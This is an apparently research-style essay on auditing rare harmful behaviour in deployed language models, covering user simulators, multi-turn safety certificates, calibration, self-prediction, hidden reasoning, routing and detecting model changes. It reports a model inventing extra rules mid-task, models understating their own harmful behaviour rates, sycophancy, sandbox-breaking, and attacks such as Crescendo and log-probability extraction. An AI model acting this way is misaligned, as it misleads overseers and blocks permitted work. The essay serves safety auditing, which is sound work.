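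The lack of objections is especially worrying for an audit because some failures happen only after a user has insisted several times, and a simulator that gives up at once will seldom reach them. This affects some topics more than others, so it also distorts order queries.

A simulator can do well in one setting and badly in another. The trained simulator humanlm-opinion was among the three closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' coding test, but it scored 46.9 in Zhou and colleagues' study, the lowest of the 16 simulators in their main table. An auditor therefore needs to check a simulator against real users of the kind of service being audited.

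There is also evidence in favour of simulators. *SimulatorArena* concludes that they can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating assistants, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found both consistency and significant differences between simulators and people. Zhou and colleagues found that some simulators produced realistic success rates without behaving realistically. They grouped tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between an agent's success rate with simulated users and with people. With GPT-4o as the user, the gap was about 10 percentage points, close to the 8 points between different groups of people, although GPT-4o's style scored only 31.5 out of 100. Matching an average success rate is easier than matching the rare conversations that end in harm, so these results support using simulators to compare assistants more than to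 estimate small risks.

### What multi-turn certificates guarantee

Some researchers avoid the question of realism by defining a set of conversations exactly and proving a limit for that set. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such definitions. One example reproduces an earlier test that draws the user's turns from a network of questions designed to elicit harmful answers. The program picks a question at random, moves to a related one for each of the next two turns, and includes the full history each time. A conversation counts as safe only if the judge finds all three replies safe.

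The program repeats this many times and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval from the number of safe conversations. If 1,000 conversations are all safe, the upper limit on the probability of an unsafe conversation is 0.0037, the same as for 1,000 clean replies. This limit applies only to random three-turn walks through that network, as scored by that judge. The interval would describe a different probability if the questions, the number of turns or the rule for choosing the next question changed.

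Chaudhary and colleagues also show an adaptive version, in which the next question is less similar to the harmful target if the model refuses and more similar if it complies. This is closer to how an attacker might behave, but the test detects refusals by looking for fixed phrases, so it can misclassify a reply and choose the wrong kind of question.

The guarantee requires conversations to be independent of each other and to come from the same distribution. Turns within a conversation can depend on each other, but nothing may carry over from one conversation to the next, and the judge must not change during the test. The interval does not correct for the judge's mistakes. Chaudhary and colleagues refer readers to the earlier work for results on the multi-turn examples. Their new results include a test that combines random prompts with Wadhwa and colleagues' tree bounds. This test showed,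 with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under prompts designed to extract one.

Lumos estimates an average over conversations. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead seek a lower bound on safety in the worst case. Their adversary sees the conversation so far and can choose any message within a few character edits of a reference message (five in the main tests), which allows it to misspell a request but not rephrase it.

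If every turn is at least 95% likely to stay safe, whatever the earlier turns were, multiplying these probabilities gives a lower bound on the chance that the whole conversation stays safe. The bound is about 0.60 for ten turns, 0.36 for twenty and 0.08 for fifty. To get a higher bound, Liu and colleagues group the states of a conversation into modes, since staying within a mode may be safer than moving between modes. In their example, a 20-turn conversation has 17 turns within a mode, each 98% safe, and three moves between modes, each 70% safe. The bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 0.24, compared with 0.12 if every turn is 90% safe.

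They also define "persistence", the chance that the next turn is safe and keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. Persistence cannot exceed the worst-case chance of a safe turn, because it requires the turn to be safe and also to keep its distance. Yet they say that using persistence can improve on simple multiplication when it does exceed that chance. Their estimates for LLaMA-2 are 0.79 for persistence and 0.78 for the worst case, so at least one must be wrong. By their own formulas, combining persistence with modes cannot give a higher limit than modes alone, but for five turns they report 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for modes alone. The published limits are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

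The table compares these limits with the share of conversations that stayed safe under Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless requests and gradually escalates.

| Model | Reported limit, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Reported limit, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
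| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Observed safety was above the limit in every case, but this only weakly supports a worst-case claim because a stronger attack might have done more damage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Crescendo also rewrites whole messages, so it falls outside the set the certificate covers. They add that the modes come from safe conversations and may not include the states an attacker would reach. The judge in these tests looked for refusal phrases and unsafe keywords, so it had the weaknesses of any word list. Even if the limit of 0.55 for GPT-4o were sound, it would allow harm in 45% of five-turn conversations, which is far too many to claim that harm is rare.

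## Three meanings of calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. An audit involves three comparisons of this kind, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

- **Estimation error** is the gap between the auditor's estimate and the model's own probability of the event.
- **Model calibration** is the agreement between the model's probabilities and text or facts in the world. Machine-learning papers usually mean this when they write "calibration".
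- **Forecast calibration** is the agreement between the auditor's forecast and what the deployed system goes on to do.

Suppose users ask a chatbot whether it will rain tomorrow, and it answers "rain" or "dry". Each row of the table after the first changes one number.

| What goes wrong | Model's probability of "rain" in the audit | Auditor's estimate | Days with rain | Users who read "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
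| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Too few samples | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Poor knowledge of the weather | 30% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| New temperature after the audit | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1.4% |

In the second row, the auditor drew ten replies and six of them happened to be "rain". In the last row, the developer released the chatbot at a temperature of 0.2 after the auditor had tested it at 1, which raises the odds against "rain" from 7:3 to about 69:1. Both errors make the auditor's forecast of what users will read inaccurate. If the chatbot's weather predictions are poor, users get bad advice about umbrellas, but the auditor has still correctly predicted how often they will get it.

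Most accuracy figures for probability queries measure estimation error. The scoring rules for rare events, for instance, compare an estimate with the model's own probability. Boyd and colleagues explicitly exclude what they call model inaccuracy, and suggest that later work study how miscalibration affects queries several steps ahead. Measuring forecast calibration requires counting what the system did after its release.

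### Why an audit can be right about a model that is wrong

The case for ignoring the model's knowledge of the world has three premises.

1. A plain sampler draws each token with exactly the probability that the network and the sampling settings give it. The number is part of the mechanism that produces the token, so it cannot be mistaken about how often the token will appear.
2. By the chain rule, a complete reply appears with the product of its tokens' probabilities. Over many independent replies to the same prompt, its frequency approaches that product.
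3. Whether a reply belongs to the event depends on its text and on the judge. Adding up the probabilities of all the replies in the event therefore gives the event's frequency.

None of these premises requires the model's answers to be correct. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 when asked for the capital of Australia, about 80% of users who ask will see "Sydney", and an audit that reports 0.8 is correct. If the audited event is a false answer, the judge needs the correct answer, Canberra, but the model doesn't.

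A model's ignorance does not by itself bias the audit, but the premises can fail for other reasons, such as a change of sampling settings or a poor judge.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can pick a digit from 0 to 9 at random. Qwen3-8B favours 7 and 5 at both low and high temperatures, so it is a poor random number generator. With reasoning turned off, the models' first-token probabilities agreed with the digits they produced. With reasoning turned on, a model may settle on a digit before it starts its answer. The probabilities at the start of the answer describe only one line of reasoning, so an auditor has to sample the reasoning as well.

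### When the model stands in for something else

The argument covers only text that the audited model writes. If an auditor also uses the model to write the user's turns, its probabilities for those turns are predictions of what people would write, and the deployed sampler never draws from them. As with any simulated user, mistakes in these predictions can bias the audit, even if it measures the model's replies accurately.

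Similarly, when an auditor examines an open model in place of a closed one, the probabilities are exact for the open model but only a forecast for the closed one.

Researchers can also use a model to predict how the public would answer a survey. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that next-token probabilities usually concentrate on a few answers, far more than people's opinions do. The paper instead has the model write out a percentage for each answer, because this method did better in an earlier comparison. A stated estimate can be the better choice here because the goal is to estimate public opinion, and the model's own probability is only a means of guessing it.

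Boyd and colleagues model user behaviour, which also means making predictions about people. They give the example of a system that recommends dropping a student from an online course because its model wrongly predicts that the student won't take part. An accurate estimate of the model's probability would not prevent that mistake.

### How small errors grow over many steps

When a model predicts the world, small errors at each step can multiply. Suppose a person has a 98% chance of not opening an app at each step, and the model's estimate is 98.98%, which is 1% too high in relative terms. The true probability that the app stays closed for 200 steps is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. The model's probability is 12.9%, too high by a factor of 1.01²⁰⁰, or 7.3.

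This happens because all the errors are in the same direction. If each step's figure were equally likely to be 1% too high or 1% too low, independently of the others, most of the errors would cancel, and the typical error after 200 steps would be only about 15%. You can't tell which case applies from a model's average accuracy on the next step.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that the errors of early neural language models shared a direction. They measured each model's uncertainty about the next word as the equivalent number of equally likely words. For GPT-2, this number rose from 23.7 on human text to 61.2 on the model's own long texts. It also rose for the other three models, with the smallest increase from 28.1 to 34.7.

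The usual explanation is that a model learns from human text but has to continue its own when generating. One odd word makes the next prediction less certain, which makes another odd word more likely. Braverman and colleagues prove that good next-word predictions do not rule out this drift, which in the worst case can grow with the square root of the text's length. They also describe a correction that raises the probability of every possible text to the same power and rescales the results. The correction would remove the drift and improve the model's fit to human text, but the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts. An approximate version lowered the figure for one model's own text by around 20.

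Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested four families of newer models with up to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Before any chat training, their uncertainty still rose as the text they generated got longer, while their uncertainty about human text stayed level or fell slightly.

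Model size helped little with ordinary text. In the two newer families, a model ten times larger had an error about a quarter smaller on articles and stories, and a little over half smaller on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary text contains more rare words, and even a large model will always have seen some of them only once. They say the link between rare words and the effect of size needs testing on more datasets.

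Chatbots can nevertheless write long, coherent replies. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and training on instructions reduce the uncertainty but make the models worse at predicting human text. After instruction training, the largest models had too little uncertainty. A chatbot used to forecast what people will write may therefore leave out too many possibilities.

If an audit concerns the model's own replies, the drift is part of the behaviour that users see. Sampling full-length replies captures the drift, but computing probabilities along passages written by people misses it, because the model never continues from its own mistakes.

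### What post-training does to model calibration

Developers turn a text predictor, or base model, into a chatbot by post-training it on instructions and on ratings of its answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier works, including OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for the finding that base models are well calibrated and that post-training harms their calibration. OpenAI also reports that post-training improved GPT-4's performance on measures of factuality, so a model can become more accurate and less calibrated at the same time.

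An example shows why rewards for good answers can have this effect. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. A calibrated model that writes A 70% of the time and B the other 30% is right in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of its replies. A model that always writes A is right 70% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although the evidence for A has not changed.

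Two papers from 2025 found the same pattern in newer models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* describes overconfidence in several post-trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adjusting the temperature reduces this overconfidence, but choosing the right temperature normally requires questions with known answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* found marked overconfidence in a version of Llama-3.1-8B after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Further fine-tuning improved the model's calibration.

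It is less clear how much of the damage comes from the training itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* points out that earlier studies tested chat models only in the chat format, where replies often begin with words like "Certainly". Those studies could not separate the effect of the training from that of the format.

### Calibration over meanings

The probability of an answer such as "Paris" is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether such sums are calibrated. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among questions with a confidence of 70%, the largest group is correct 70% of the time.

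The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on questions about mathematics and general knowledge, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, whether they replied with a word or a full sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also been trained with DPO.

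This result is surprising for base models, because their training loss is computed token by token, without reference to meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it using that loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the real text. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probabilities of all wordings of its most likely answer until they total 60% would cut the part of the loss due to the choice of answer from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. DPO and reinforcement learning use other objectives, so this argument gives no reason to expect calibration after them.

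The theory also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons before it answers, because the model often can't predict its final answer in advance. On mathematics problems, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. For grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up only a modest share of the 50 replies. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question. Where the add-ons did this well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The theory's full argument is still a conjecture, because they prove one of its three steps and only weaker versions of the other two.

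An audit of the model's own replies should measure overconfidence as part of the model's behaviour. If post-training raises the share of replies that give a particular wrong answer from 70% to 98%, a correct audit reports 98%. It is a mistake to read that 98% as the chance that the answer is true.

### Asking a model to predict itself

Asking a model a question is easier than measuring its probabilities, which takes many samples or access to its scores. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared the two approaches in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. For example, they measured the probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", then its probability after a question that quoted the same words and asked for the best next word. Across six models, direct measurement nearly always did at least as well on the language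 tasks. The two sets of probabilities agreed less when the question was less like plain next-word prediction.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* repeated the comparison on 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The models judged grammar accurately by either method, but the correlation between the strength of a model's stated preference and the difference in its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* suggests that the stated judgements may draw on factual knowledge about language, which is separate from what the model uses to write.

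*Strangers to Themselves* tests predictions about behaviour, which matter more to an auditor. It covers nine evaluations, including sycophancy and lying under pressure, and its models include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Each evaluation has many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The table shows the correlation between different predictions and the measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess.

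| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
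| Average measured rates of other models | 0.53 |
| New measurements of the model on similar invented scenarios | 0.14 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. The self-reports were also biased. When a high rate of a behaviour was harmful, the models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rate for AI agents in general. Larger models were no better at predicting themselves. Training a model on its own record improved its predictions of the behaviour in question but also changed that behaviour.

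The last row also shows a limit of measuring behaviour by sampling. Sampling a model's behaviour on invented scenarios predicted its behaviour in the real tests less well than showing it the test questions and asking how it would behave.

Models did better at self-prediction in other tests. *Me, Myself, and π* asked ten models to predict one of the first ten words of a reply they had not yet written, and they were right 38% to 60% of the time. Across the paper's four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. GPT-5.2 could also predict, without reasoning, roughly how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning. These predictions were closer to its decisions after reasoning than the choices it made when asked to decide immediately.

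This comparison does not control for how similar the models are, and a model always resembles itself more than any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the earlier experimental finding that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, but does not take this as evidence that models are aware of how they work.

Refusals are among the easier things for a model to predict about itself. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and two rewordings of each, then sent the same requests in new conversations. The predictions were right 80.0% of the time for Llama 3.1 405B and 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

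The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21.6 for Llama. Even good calibration of this kind is too coarse to measure rare harm. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating, it was wrong 1.7% of the time. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, the prediction "I will refuse" is almost always right, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how often the model complies.

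## Whether the audited probabilities are those of the deployed system

The text a user sees depends not only on the model's next-token probabilities but also on sampling settings, instructions that the user never sees, and often other programs. An auditor who examines only the network can therefore calculate everything correctly and still describe a different system from the one people use.

### Sampling settings and hidden instructions

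*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines log-probabilities at temperature 1 and before any truncation. If the deployed system uses other settings, the auditor has to apply them at every token and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 before multiplying them across tokens.

For a temperature τ below 1, a short list of log-probabilities is usually enough to estimate the new probabilities. The new probability of a token is p^(1/τ), divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary. Let r be the total probability of the tokens missing from the list, and m the smallest probability on it. The missing tokens add at most r × m^(1/τ − 1) to the sum. With r = 0.02, m = 0.001 and τ = 0.5, they add at most 0.00002, which is negligible.

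Truncation is a bigger problem because it can remove a possible reply entirely. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, says that the GPT-5 models run with top-p fixed at 0.98. Suppose that a model with this setting assigns a probability of 0.985 to opening with a refusal token and 0.01 to opening with an agreeing token. The refusal token reaches 0.98 by itself, so the sampler removes every other token and no user sees the agreeing reply. If the refusal token had a probability of 0.975, the sampler would keep the agreeing token, which would appear in about one in 100 replies.

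A probability that is zero because of truncation becomes nonzero if the developer turns truncation off. Temperature can matter as much, as Nazeri and colleagues showed with their tree bounds.

With a system prompt s, the auditor's query becomes P(reply in Q | s, x), and a model has a different harm rate for each company that writes its own s. An auditor therefore needs the real system prompt, or a sample of those in use. The system prompt can also change overnight. In 2025 the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt three times. xAI, its developer, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the other.

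The context also includes the model's own earlier text. In Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), an Anthropic executive explains that Claude sometimes makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. An audit that starts every test in a new conversation would miss this behavior.

### Hidden reasoning

The user of a reasoning model often sees only a summary of its chain of reasoning, or nothing at all. The probability of an answer is a sum over every chain that could come before it:

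P(answer | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(answer | x, z), over all chains of reasoning z

If an auditor samples one chain and computes the probability of a harmful answer after it, the result is P(answer | x, z), which applies only to that chain. Suppose that 999 chains in 1,000 end in a decision to refuse, after which a harmful answer has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the remaining one ends in a decision to help, after which the probability is 0.9. The true rate of harmful answers is about 0.0009, but a single sampled chain will almost certainly give 10⁻⁸, which is 90,000 times too low.

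Averaging over enough chains of thought gives the right estimate, but using exact answer probabilities barely reduces the number of chains needed. In the example, it reduces the variance by only a tenth compared with sampling complete replies and counting, because the chain already largely determines the answer. With 1,000 chains, there is still a 37% chance that none ends in a decision to help.

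Hidden reasoning matters more than the other layers of the deployed system. Someone with the weights can quickly recompute the probabilities for a new temperature or system prompt, but the probability of an answer after hidden reasoning is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning, and there are too many chains of a thousand tokens or more to add up. A tree of continuations also has to extend through the reasoning before it reaches the first word of the answer. Shortcuts that use only the answer's first token, such as the probability that it opens with a refusal, become conditional on the chain the model happened to write.

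Naive sampling still works even if the auditor never sees the reasoning. Each reply comes with a freshly drawn reasoning chain, so the fraction of harmful answers estimates the probability of a harmful answer summed over all chains. If the audit is about what users see, the judge should read only the answer.

The amount of reasoning is also a setting. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, GPT-6.1 Terra has six reasoning levels from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default, and an application can change the level during a conversation. Each level gives a different distribution over reasoning chains. Turning reasoning off makes the probabilities much easier to compute, but they then belong to a different configuration from the one users get by default.

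### Tools, filters and routing

When a model calls a tool such as a web search, the result enters its context, but the probability of that result depends on the outside world. As with a user's turns, the auditor has to sample or simulate tool results, and their probabilities cancel from the importance weights. Recorded results work only as long as the model makes the same calls as before. GPT-6 can keep reasoning while a tool runs, so the text it produces may also depend on how long a search takes. If the event is an action, such as deleting a file, the judge has to read the tool calls as well as the reply.

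An output filter removes some harmful replies before anyone sees them. If f(y) is the chance that the filter stops reply y,

P(user sees harm | x) = Σ P(y | x) × (1 − f(y)), over every harmful y

If 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful and the filter stops 95% of those, users see harm once in 200,000 replies. This estimate is right only if the filter stops 95% of the harmful replies that this model writes, which may be unlike the examples on which the developer tested it. If the auditor's judge is a classifier much like the filter, it will tend to miss the same harmful replies, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that none get through.

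Outsiders often can't reproduce the filter. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that for Claude Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a further check.

A provider can also hand a request to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's outputs. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers those requests instead, and the user gets a notice. If ρ(x) is the chance that the classifiers flag prompt x,

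P(harm | x) = (1 − ρ(x)) × P(harm | x, main model) + ρ(x) × P(harm | x, fallback model)

In Anthropic's early data, the fallback was used in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average covers ordinary use. A safety audit may consist almost entirely of requests on the blocked topics, and would then mostly measure Opus 4.8. Even so, the main model can account for most of the risk. Suppose that classifiers flag 90% of a set of dangerous requests, and that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 for the main model and 1 in 100,000 for the fallback. The overall rate is about 1 in 9,000, and 92% of the harm comes from the 10% of requests that the classifiers missed. An auditor should record which model gave each answer and estimate each model's contribution to the overall rate separately.

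These arrangements vary by customer. Developers can set Fable 5 to refuse flagged requests instead of passing them on, as *Behold Mythos!* explains, and the fallback term then drops out. The arrangements also change between versions, so an estimate of ρ for one version is out of date by the next. With Fable 5.2, released in November, Opus 4.8 handles the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles the biology ones. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing.

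For a short time, some of this was invisible to users. According to a passage of Anthropic's system card quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would itself answer requests to help build frontier language models, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through changes to the prompt, steering vectors (which alter the internal activations) or light fine-tuning, without notifying the user. An outside auditor would have measured an altered model on those prompts and the ordinary model on all others, with nothing in the replies to show which had answered. Infobae reports that Anthropic withdrew these measures on 10 June after researchers complained. The company told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that its API would return a reason. An auditor can then estimate ρ by counting the fallbacks.

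### Numerical variation

Even with every setting fixed, a provider's computers don't produce exactly the same probabilities each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. At that setting the model always picks the most probable token, so identical probabilities would have produced identical replies. Instead there were 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

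The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests in the batch changes the order of the additions, so a reply depends slightly on how busy the server is. When the researchers made the order independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies were the same, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

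So even at temperature 0, a "deterministic" system can give different replies to the same prompt, each at some rate. If a harmful reply depends on the outcome of a near tie, like the one between Queens and New York City, a single greedy test will probably miss it, but some users will still get it. The auditor has to repeat the test, preferably at different times of day.

At temperature 1, rounding shifts a token's score slightly, which multiplies its probability by a number close to one, even when that probability is below one in a billion. These factors multiply across a reply, so if rounding made every token in a 300-token reply 0.1% too likely, the reply's probability would be 35% too high.

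Larger gaps can arise between two programs that run the same model. Thinking Machines compared the log-probabilities from its sampling and training software and found a divergence of around 0.001 in one training run, with occasional spikes. If that is an average per token and the gaps are independent, the two programs' probabilities for a 1,000-token reply would typically differ by a factor of about 4. That is tolerable compared with the other errors in estimating rare harm, but an auditor who uses importance sampling should still compute the probabilities of replies with the software that serves the public, where possible.

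Truncation is the exception, because rounding can push a token across the top-p threshold. Whether a reply is possible at all can then depend on how busy the server is.

Serving mistakes can do far more damage than rounding. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

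### What an outside auditor can obtain

Outsiders can buy replies from any public model, but few of the strongest models still return log-probabilities. OpenAI tells developers to remove log-probability requests, along with the temperature and top-p settings, whenever a GPT-6 model is reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason.

| Model or provider | Log-probabilities for each token |
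|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | with reasoning off, unreliably |
| GPT-4.1 nano | up to 20 |
| xAI (2025) | 8 |
| Azure, Fireworks AI (2025) | 5 |
| Other providers that returned any, mostly for open models (2025) | 20 |

The GPT-5 row comes from developers' tests in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Several models returned the log-probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, shows a successful request for 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano. The 2025 figures are from Chauvin and colleagues, who tried every model on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered (each is one model served by one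 provider), 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. None of the endpoints they went on to track was run by Anthropic or Google. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash through the interface that imitates OpenAI's, and a reply confirmed that this interface did not support them. The thread does not establish what Google's own interface offers.

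Providers have good commercial reasons to restrict access to log-probabilities. A model's last layer multiplies an internal vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of 100,000 or more tokens. The lists of scores for different prompts are therefore much less varied than their length suggests, and anyone who collects enough of them can work out the size of the internal vector and much of the matrix. In 2024, Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. used log-probabilities to extract such information from commercial models. Other researchers have used them to reconstruct a hidden prompt. Log-probabilities also help a rival train a copy of the model, because a distribution over tokens carries more information than one sampled token.

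The probabilities a provider returns may not be the ones its sampler uses. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* believes that OpenAI computes them separately, hiding special tokens and masking the values of tokens outside the top 20. This is one user's account, but an auditor can easily check for a mismatch by sampling the first token a thousand times and comparing the counts with the stated probabilities.

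The methods described so far differ greatly in what they require.

| Access | Methods |
|---|---|
| Weights | importance sampling from a steered variant, searches guided by activations, splitting and recombination of activations, extrapolation from blended models |
| Log-probabilities, and the ability to continue a partial reply | trees of continuations, the probability of a fixed sentence, most forbidden-token queries |
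| Samples only | naive sampling, certificates for random conversations, forecasts from sampled rates, Markov chain revision if the model will continue a partial reply |

A tree can be built from only the top few log-probabilities because whatever the list leaves out counts as unexplored. Importance sampling is harder for an outside auditor. In Angell and colleagues' method, the target has to score the variant's replies, and some tokens in those replies will be far below the target's top 20.

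So outsiders can audit the strongest closed models only by naive sampling, which is expensive. For a single prompt, putting an upper limit of one in a million on the probability of a behavior takes three million replies without the behavior. At 300 tokens each and Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, those replies would cost $45,000, not counting reasoning tokens.

### Detecting a change

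An auditor who can't afford to repeat the whole audit can at least check whether the system is still the one that the audit covered. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, need only samples for this. They send the same prompts to the original and the current model, and a judge gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier batches, then bets on the difference between the scores. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each prompt

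new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where b and b′ are the scores of the original and current replies, and ε is the amount of change that the auditor is willing to tolerate. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. If there has been no change beyond ε, no betting strategy can expect a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore look at the result after every batch and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. A steady gain of 5% per prompt would trigger the alarm after 62 prompts.

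Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to undo their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts and no tolerance for differences, the test caught even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. Comparing a model with itself gave false alarms less than 5% of the time. They also tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, all of which made it more toxic. One test allowed for as much difference as new sampling settings alone would cause, and it still detected all five changes. The most toxic of the five models was further from the original than a version someone deliberately trained to refuse less.

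The test needs a judge for the behaviour in question. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only after a secret trigger.

Log-probability tracking compares two systems without a judge. Chauvin and colleagues send each system the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and repeat this ten times. They average each token's log-probability over the repeats to smooth out rounding noise, then take the mean absolute difference between the two systems' averages. To test whether this difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the results between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original.

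The evaluation used 290 altered versions of five open models. The accuracy figure below is the chance that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |

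The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning, was hard for every method to detect because it changes the weights much less.

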